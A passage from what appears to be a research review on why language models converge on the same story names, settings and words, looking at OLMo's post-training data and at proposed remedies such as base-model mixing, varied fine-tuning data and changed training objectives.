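OLMo's choice of names follows its post-training data. In novels and web fiction, Mara is the most common of the three names and Elara the least common. The order is reversed in the post-training fiction and in OLMo's own stories. If post-training had only made the most common name in web fiction more common, OLMo would use Mara most.

The proportions in OLMo's stories also nearly match the three post-training rates raised to a power of about 2.7. Sharpening would produce this pattern, but here the ranking comes from the post-training data rather than the web. With only three names, the match could be a coincidence, since two unrelated rankings of three items agree one time in six.

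Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories in four languages around five given objects. When prompted with text, each of the three Qwen models they tested used the name Elara more than any other. OLMo's Think version may therefore have learned the name from its teacher QwQ, which comes from the same developer as Qwen. But OLMo's mid-training data also included text from QwQ, so the base model could have had the preference before post-training began.

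The names differ between developers, though. Gemini used "Elias" 10,752 times per million words, GPT used "Mara" 10,718 times, and Claude seldom used any of the three names. Hamilton and Mimno's abstract reports "little difference between models", but although the models share the lighthouse, they differ in what they name its keeper.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, found a similar split when they asked for fictional experts, using 30 prompts per model. Gemini 2.5 Flash named Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 named Elena Vasquez in 66%. GPT models favoured Elara Voss, but in at most 23% of answers. These results are good evidence that a model repeats the same names, but not that models from different developers agree on them. A later Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, named Elena Vasquez in only 6% of its answers. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the decline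 to deliberate suppression, but the frequencies alone can't show why it happened.

The post-training data therefore explain OLMo's names better than they explain the lighthouse, which is what the four developers' models share. "Lighthouse" is only about twice as common in the post-training fiction as in web fiction, and OLMo uses it almost 200 times as often as the post-training fiction does. OLMo's occupations don't match the post-training data either. "Mayor" is nearly three times as common as "keeper" in that data, but OLMo uses "keeper" more than twice as often as "mayor".

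### The 3,053 stories

Hamilton and Mimno found 3,053 post-training stories that contained at least one of the 11 words. The share was higher in the later stages:

| Stage | Stories | Stories with one of the words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

The stages add up to 3,010 rather than 3,053, and the paper doesn't explain the small difference. About 70% of these stories are in the SFT data, so the higher shares at later stages don't show that those stages had more influence. For DPO, the researchers counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, the pairs don't push the model towards lighthouses. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, so the effect of stories already in the dataset is even less clear.

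The search shows that OLMo encountered such stories in post-training, but nobody has trained the model without them to see whether the lighthouses disappear. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they describe this work as "end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its training documents. The other three developers don't publish their data, so the paper's suggestion that all current models probably used the same preference data is a guess.

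The stories in OLMo's data may also be a result of the pattern rather than its origin. The names of several source datasets end in "r1", which suggests that DeepSeek's R1 wrote the answers. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a training example in which the user asks for a spooky story about a lighthouse keeper and the assistant names him Elias. If a chatbot wrote that answer, a model trained on it could learn the name from the chatbot. That would explain how the habit passes from one model to another, but not how the first model acquired it.

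Stories written by chatbots can also end up on the web and in later training data. Brzozowski and Chung found 816 web pages that mention Elara Voss, and a later crawl could include any of them. OLMo's web fiction may already contain some chatbot stories, since "Elara" occurs 1.2 times per million words there, compared with 0.03 times in the Reddit stories.

### Are lighthouse stories the safe choice?

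Hamilton and Mimno suggest that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving the "safest" stories. Much of the fiction in OLMo's post-training data is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and some of it contains adult material. A developer that discourages such content would steer the model away from a large part of the fiction it was trained on.

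This could help explain why different companies' models converge, because most companies discourage the same things, but it can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a model ignored every unsafe story and copied the rest in proportion. For the 3,053 stories to make up 88% of what was left, the model would have to ignore about 96% of all the stories but none of the 3,053. It would probably ignore some of those too, since they cover many topics, including fan fiction and toilet humour.

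Sharpening could make up the difference if lighthouse stories were already the most common kind of safe story. The conjecture doesn't explain why they would be more common than stories about a school or a bakery, which are just as harmless. Researchers could test it by giving a reward model pairs of stories that differ only in their setting. If safety is the reason, lighthouses should score no higher than other harmless settings, but all of these should score higher than fan fiction or adult stories.

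### "Serendipity"

The chatbots' favourite word also seems to emerge during post-training. Parikh asked each checkpoint of OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word and got about 200 usable answers from each.

| Stage | Share of answers that were "serendipity" |
|---|---|
| Base | 0% (0 of 199) |
| SFT | 14% (27 of 198) |
| DPO | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2% |

After SFT, "serendipity" was the model's most common answer, at 14%. The base model gave it in none of 199 answers, though its true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. Even then, the rate would have risen at least about ninefold. Part of that increase may come from learning to answer at all, and Parikh does not report separately how the base model ranked "serendipity" in his question-and-answer format.

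The later stages make this result hard to extend to other developers. OLMo ended at 2%, while the 105 chatbots averaged 46%. Either other developers' later training doesn't reduce use of the word as OLMo's did, or their models learned it differently. OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B never produced the word in 50 attempts at each stage. A checkpoint with a true rate of 14% would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of never producing it in 50 attempts, so SFT doesn't always make the word a common answer.

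Parikh also searched OLMo's SFT data and found "serendipity" in only 395 of 2.15 million examples. Some of those examples are much closer to his prompt than others, including conversations in which the assistant calls a made-up tool that supplies random words. The tool returned "serendipity" 21 times, more than any other word. SFT normally trains a model only on the assistant's own text, so these conversations would matter mainly where the assistant repeated the word to the user.

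Parikh describes the link as a correlation, not a demonstrated cause. A language model wrote the tool's replies, so, as with the lighthouse stories, OLMo may have picked up a preference that another model already had.

### Could the base models already favour these answers?

The amplification account requires a base model to rank lighthouses first after a bare request such as "Write a story". They needn't be common in fiction for that, since novels and most fan fiction don't begin with such a request. Likewise, "serendipity" could be rare overall but common on pages where people name a favourite word. At four or five mentions per million words, "lighthouse" would still appear millions of times in a corpus of several trillion words, which gives a base model plenty of text to learn such an association.

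The same objection applied to the general test of word frequency, and in both cases it is easy to make after seeing the answer. Samanta and colleagues couldn't trace tuned models' choices of colour or metaphor, which are the answers most like these, to any base-model distribution they sampled. The Reddit stories also count somewhat against the objection, because they were written in reply to requests for stories and almost never mention a lighthouse.

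Context could also support the post-training account. Most stories in the post-training data may answer detailed requests that specify the characters and setting. If fewer than about 6,100 stories answered open requests, and all of the 3,053 stories were among them, the 3,053 would be a majority of the answers to open requests. OLMo could then have learned to write about lighthouses by copying the usual answer to an open request. Hamilton and Mimno published the document identifiers, so other researchers could sort the requests and check.

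The rarity of these stories also does not rule out a large effect. In the injection experiments by Fortier and colleagues, a model learned an implausible metaphor from just a few copies. Thousands of different stories with the same setting might likewise teach a model that setting, though nobody has tested this.

### How to test where the lighthouse came from

Hamilton and Mimno sampled only the finished OLMo 3 model, so the easiest test is to collect stories from every public checkpoint. For the base model, researchers could use a checkpoint from before mid-training, when OLMo had not yet seen the added chatbot text. They could prompt it with a few human-written requests and stories, none with a lighthouse, followed by "Write a story". If lighthouses were already the most common setting at that checkpoint, the result would strongly support the amplification account. If they became common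 only after SFT, researchers would still need to try other prompts, because SFT might have selected a preference that the base model already had but the first prompt didn't bring out.

Researchers could then repeat post-training without the 3,053 stories. They would train a second copy with the same number of other stories removed instead, to check that any change came from losing those particular stories. A third copy would keep the stories but replace every lighthouse with a windmill and every Elias with an equally rare name. If that model wrote about windmills, the post-training data would have determined its most common setting. If it still wrote about lighthouses, the tendency would have come from somewhere else, most likely the base model. Parikh proposes a similar removal test for "serendipity".

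These tests would explain OLMo's habits, but not why other developers' models share them. To investigate that, researchers could fine-tune base models from several developers on the windmill stories. If all of them began to write about windmills, this would show that shared post-training data can make different developers' models agree, even on a setting that none of them had favoured before.

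## What each explanation predicts for remedies

The three explanations for why chatbots agree predict that different remedies would reduce the agreement, so trying a remedy can also test the explanations. The table lists the predicted effect on agreement between developers' models if every developer made the same change or, in the last row, if each used a different corpus.

| Change | Pretraining account | Post-training account | Amplification account |
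|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the base model, or mix it in | Little change | Falls, and favourites differ | Falls, but favourites stay the same |
| Prompt for variety | Models move together to the usual reply to the new request | Falls, unless tuning data taught a shared reply to the new request | Models spread out, then agree on the new request's favourite |
| Use more varied SFT data | Little change | Falls, and favourites may differ | Falls, but favourites stay the same |
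| Change the preference objective | Little change | Falls if rewards no longer favour the same answers | Falls as sharpening weakens, but favourites stay the same |
| Pretrain on different corpora | Falls | Little change | Falls, though each model still repeats itself |

A remedy can work without acting on the original cause. In the earlier example of 96 jokes, two sharpened models with the same favourite match 75% of the time, compared with 1.2% without sharpening. Changing post-training could therefore remove nearly all the agreement, even if the shared favourite came from pretraining. To tell the post-training and amplification accounts apart, researchers also need to check whether the models still have the same favourite after the change.

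Most tests of remedies measure only how much one model repeats itself. Average convergence between models can't exceed average repetition, so a large enough fall in repetition must also reduce convergence. A smaller fall may leave convergence unchanged.

### Drawing on the base model

Base models give more varied answers than tuned models, but many are bad. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B each answer a set of open-ended requests ten times, then grouped the replies to each request by meaning. The base model's replies fell into 8.13 groups on average and the tuned model's into 2.58. However, the base model's replies averaged 1.28 when scored by a reward model, compared with 7.62 for the tuned model's.

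BACo runs a base model and a tuned model together and chooses between them as it writes, switching only between words. One rule uses the base model when its most likely next token has a probability below a threshold, which happens where many continuations are plausible. Another uses the tuned model for function words such as "and" and "if", to keep the style coherent. Raising the threshold has the base model write more of the text, which increases variety but somewhat reduces quality.

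BACo's best combination of rules beat the strongest rival methods by 21.3% on a joint measure of diversity and quality. That figure isn't the reduction in repetition, and the measure covers only variety within one system. Wang and colleagues tested BACo on Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which come from different developers, so comparing the two systems' answers to the same requests would show whether BACo also made them agree less.

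The effect of mixing in base models would probably depend on the topic. In the metaphor experiments, the base models used the same image most often for doubt but not for time, so mixing them in might make chatbots' most common images differ only for time.

### Prompting for variety

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, found that each model's answers remained very similar, and concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence about other changes made when a model is used, and that Jiang and colleagues didn't test any change to training. They also cite a reanalysis of the human ratings collected by min-p's developers, which found no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling. If min-p doesn't increase variety in general, it wouldn't be expected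 to do so here.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested five new versions of the request for a metaphor on the same 15 models and 12 topics. One was the poet prompt described earlier. Another told the model to consider which metaphor most language models would produce, then deliberately choose a different approach. The table shows how the poet prompt affected effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary.

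| Effective rank of | Plain request | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One model's answers | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| The 15 models' average answers | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| All the answers pooled | 43.7 | 120.2 |

The differences between models increased the least, and one of the three measures of those differences did not increase. This fits the earlier calculation, in which most of the drop in convergence came from each model varying its own answers.

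A language model also sorted the answers by their main idea. The most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers it could classify with the plain request, and about 35% with the most effective prompts. The chance that two classifiable answers drawn from the pool would both use that idea therefore fell from 23% to about 12%. But the share of answers the model couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, so the prompts did not clearly add new ideas.

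Another prompting method, Verbalized Sampling, comes from Zhang and colleagues' paper on typicality bias. The user asks for several answers in one reply, with a probability for each. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested it on two tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 story prompts and 30 stories per prompt. Diversity, measured as 1 minus average cosine similarity, rose from 30.2% to 42.1% for Qwen and from 29.9% to 40.7% for Llama. Judged quality also rose, by 6 points out of 100 for Qwen and 4 for Llama.

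Xu and colleagues didn't compare Qwen's stories with Llama's, but their figures limit how similar the two sets can be. With Verbalized Sampling, average repetition fell from about 0.70 to 0.59, so the average similarity between the two models' stories can't exceed 0.59. This similarity must have fallen if it was higher than that before, but otherwise it may not have changed.

Prompting also has limits within a single model. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of several sizes for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Asking tuned models to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one conversation, increased variety, but neither method matched the variety of the base models.

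### An unusual fruit

Even when a prompt makes models abandon their usual answer, they may move to the same new one. Parikh asked the 44 models in an earlier version of his census to name a fruit, then to name an unusual fruit. The number of distinct answers rose from 4 to 12, but 44% of the answers to the second request were "durian", 34% were "rambutan", and the top three fruits accounted for 84%.

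These shares imply that two different models would name the same unusual fruit about 30% of the time. In the later census of 105 models, 83% of answers to the plain request were "apple", so two models matched at least 69% of the time. The comparison is rough because the groups of models differ, but it suggests that asking for an "unusual" fruit removed more than half of the agreement. The answers became more varied, but many models still chose the same new fruit.

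The amplification account predicts this pattern. Durian is probably a standard example of an unusual fruit in English text, and sharpening would turn that tendency into a strong preference. The post-training account can also explain the pattern if developers' tuning data contain similar requests for unusual things. Without human answers to the same request, we can't tell whether 44% is high, since many people might also think of durian first.

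If the amplification account is right, asking every model for something unusual is a poor way to make their answers differ. Varying the request between conversations would work better, for example by asking for a fruit that grows in a randomly chosen country. Models given the same country might still name the same fruit, but models given different countries would seldom do so.

### More varied fine-tuning data

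Because SFT teaches a model to copy its data, more varied data should produce more varied answers. Springer and colleagues tested this with sets of about 200,000 short synthetic stories, each set spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. They fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on each set. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics.

Xu and colleagues built more varied data for 10,000 writing prompts. They collected answers to each prompt from several teacher models, grouped them by meaning, and repeatedly chose the answer that added the most groups not yet covered. Their full method, PRISM, also adds random noise to the model's internal representation of certain markers in the prompt, during both training and use. The model learns to give different answers when the noise differs. The table shows results for the same story prompts as before.

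| Method | Qwen diversity | Qwen quality | Llama diversity | Llama quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tuned model | 30.2 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 36.0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 30.9 | 43.7 | 29.6 | 41.7 |
| SFT on varied answers | 40.1 | 41.8 | 38.4 | 44.3 |
| SFT on varied answers, with noise | 41.4 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 48.8 |

When researchers kept the noise but chose the teachers' answers at random, diversity was about 4 points lower, so the choice of answers mattered. These gains are in the variety of each model's own answers. Qwen and Llama learned from the same kind of varied answers, which could have made their preferences more alike even as each model became less repetitive.

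More variety isn't always better, however. Skobelev and colleagues compare a model with the people it is supposed to imitate. Let C(p) be the probability that two people give the same answer, and C(q) the probability that two of the model's answers match. Their ratio, R = C(q)/C(p), is above 1 if the model repeats itself too much and below 1 if its answers are too varied. Averaged over repeated training runs,

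E[R] = 1 + (V + |b|² + 2 p·b) / C(p)

Here V measures how much the model's probabilities vary from run to run, and b is the average error in those probabilities. V and |b|² can't be negative, so they can only increase repetition. The last term, p·b, is negative if the model tends to give too little probability to the answers people give most often.

For example, suppose 80% of people say "oak" and 20% say "maple", while every training run produces a model that says each half the time. Then V = 0, |b|² = 0.18 and 2 p·b = −0.36, so R is about 0.74 and the model is too varied. In a test with an artificial language, small models trained from random starting weights were too varied when they had very little data, but mostly too repetitive when they had more.

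The researchers also fine-tuned four small chatbots on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and listed the possible answers. Before this training, three of the chatbots had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The other, Qwen3.5-2B, started near 1, but a small amount of fine-tuning on one survey raised its ratio to 2.2. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey.

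The starting point was different in programming, where two Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than human solutions accepted by a programming site, while two Qwen models wrote programs that were more varied. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models closer to the human level of variety. Unlike the human solutions, the models' programs didn't have to be correct, so errors may explain some of Qwen's extra variety.

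### What a human target would do to agreement

The survey experiment compared each model with people, not with other models. A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that a model prefers the same answers as people, only that it repeats them about as often. But Skobelev and colleagues also prove a bound that applies to models that fit the human distribution well:

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

The same reasoning extends to agreement between two models. If k lies between 0 and 1, its average over pairs of answers can't change by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of pairs. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the divergence between them. For one answer from each of two independent models, the divergence is the sum of the two models' divergences from the human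 distribution, so

|B_AB − C(p)| ≤ √{[KL(p ‖ q_A) + KL(p ‖ q_B)] / 2}

If both models fit people's answers closely, they will agree about as often as two people do. They would still share a favourite answer but give it only as often as people do, so both would name "oak" about 10% of the time rather than at least 90%. This remedy would work whichever explanation is right, provided the developers had enough human answers to the right kinds of requests and later training didn't narrow the models' answers again.

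### Changed objectives

A developer could also keep the same data and change what training rewards. In the earlier formula for typicality bias, preference optimization raises the starting model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, where α is the strength of the bias and β that of the penalty. Suppose the developer adds a bonus of −γ log p(y), which is larger for answers the starting model finds unlikely. For equally good answers, the power becomes

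1 + (α − γ)/β

If γ equals α, the power is 1 and sharpening stops. If γ equals α + β, the power is 0 and all equally good answers become equally likely. In the earlier example of two models with the same favourite among four answers, the chance of a match falls from 51% at power 4 to 28% at power 1 and 25% at power 0, so most of the benefit comes from stopping the sharpening. Raising γ above α is riskier, because nonsense is also unlikely text and would earn a large bonus unless the reward model reliably gave it a low score.

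Karouzos and colleagues list several proposals of this kind, including reinforcement learning that constrains entropy and preference optimization that accounts for diversity. Wang and colleagues say that adding diversity to the preference objective is effective but may weaken a model's safety and helpfulness. Neither paper reports whether such training makes different developers' models agree less.

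Changing the preference objective may also come too late. The Think version of OLMo 3 lost most of its variety during SFT, so there was little left for a better DPO objective to preserve. Xu and colleagues instead tested GEM, a change to the SFT objective that aims to keep the model's probabilities spread out. They again measured variety within one model. On the story prompts, Qwen's diversity was 42.3 with GEM and 30.9 with ordinary SFT, and quality was slightly higher. The gain for Llama was similar.

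### Why two studies disagree about where to intervene

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that lost diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, while the model is being used. Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence may be "difficult to mitigate through post-alignment interventions alone". If "post-alignment interventions" means changes made after post-training, the two papers agree on this point. But Fortier and colleagues also suggest that more varied instruction data might not directly solve the problem, whereas Karouzos and colleagues think the composition of that data largely determines how much variety a model loses.

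Both conclusions go further than the experiments support. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think model skip its written reasoning, which restored little variety on most tasks. This is evidence against one inference-time change, but they didn't test prompts that ask for variety or mixing in a base model, both of which increased variety in other studies. Their results also suggest that post-training can restore variety, since the Instruct version's SFT recovered a median of 40% of the variety that Think's SFT had removed.

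Fortier and colleagues only tested adding single metaphors to the data, and they acknowledge that broader changes might have a different effect. When Springer and colleagues changed the range of topics across a whole dataset, the model's range of topics changed with it.

The two groups also studied different things. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much a model repeats itself, while Fortier and colleagues mainly examined which answers it prefers. Better SFT data could make a model say "time is a river" less often without changing which answer it prefers. On the amplification account, that alone would reduce agreement between different developers' models, so both groups could be right about what they measured.

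### Changing the pretraining text

Springer and colleagues changed pretraining by adding tags to the documents rather than choosing different documents. A language model wrote short tags for each passage, such as its topic, location and characters, and the researchers trained their models on the tags and text together. During SFT, the models learned to write answers that fit the tags, but the researchers excluded the tags from the loss so that SFT wouldn't directly teach the models which tags to choose. When someone asks for a story, the model writes tags first. In one example, it chose Baghdad and a character named Mir Hussein, then included him in the story.

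To measure variety, another language model labelled features of each story, such as its genre and location, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels. For models with 2.5 billion parameters:

| Model | Entropy of story features |
|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary pretraining | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.88 |
| Tags in pretraining and SFT | 8.30 |
| The same model, without writing tags first | 7.01 |

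The method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between ordinary SFT and the base model, and average accuracy on nine standard tests was almost unchanged. When researchers used tags only in post-training, variety stayed close to that of ordinary SFT. Changing only post-training wasn't enough for this method because the model had never learned to choose varied tags, not because the original web text lacked variety.

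The results are hard to reconcile with a pretraining explanation in which base models already repeat themselves as much as tuned ones. They don't show whether different developers' models would agree less with each other. Developers who used this method on similar web text might get models with nearly the same preferences, but these would be spread over so many stories that two models would rarely write the same one.

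Evidence about different corpora is less direct. The mathematics experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that changing the pretraining mix can change which pattern later training amplifies. Phi-4's unusual corpus may also help explain why its answers differ from those of other models.

A developer would also have to know which text to change. Models trained on two different sets of pages could still learn to name the same favourite tree. Removing the most common words wouldn't reliably help, because chatbots' favourites usually aren't the most common candidates.

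Even if different corpora gave models different most likely answers, the benefit would go mainly to people who consult several chatbots. In the example of 96 jokes, each sharpened model would still tell its own most likely joke 87% of the time.
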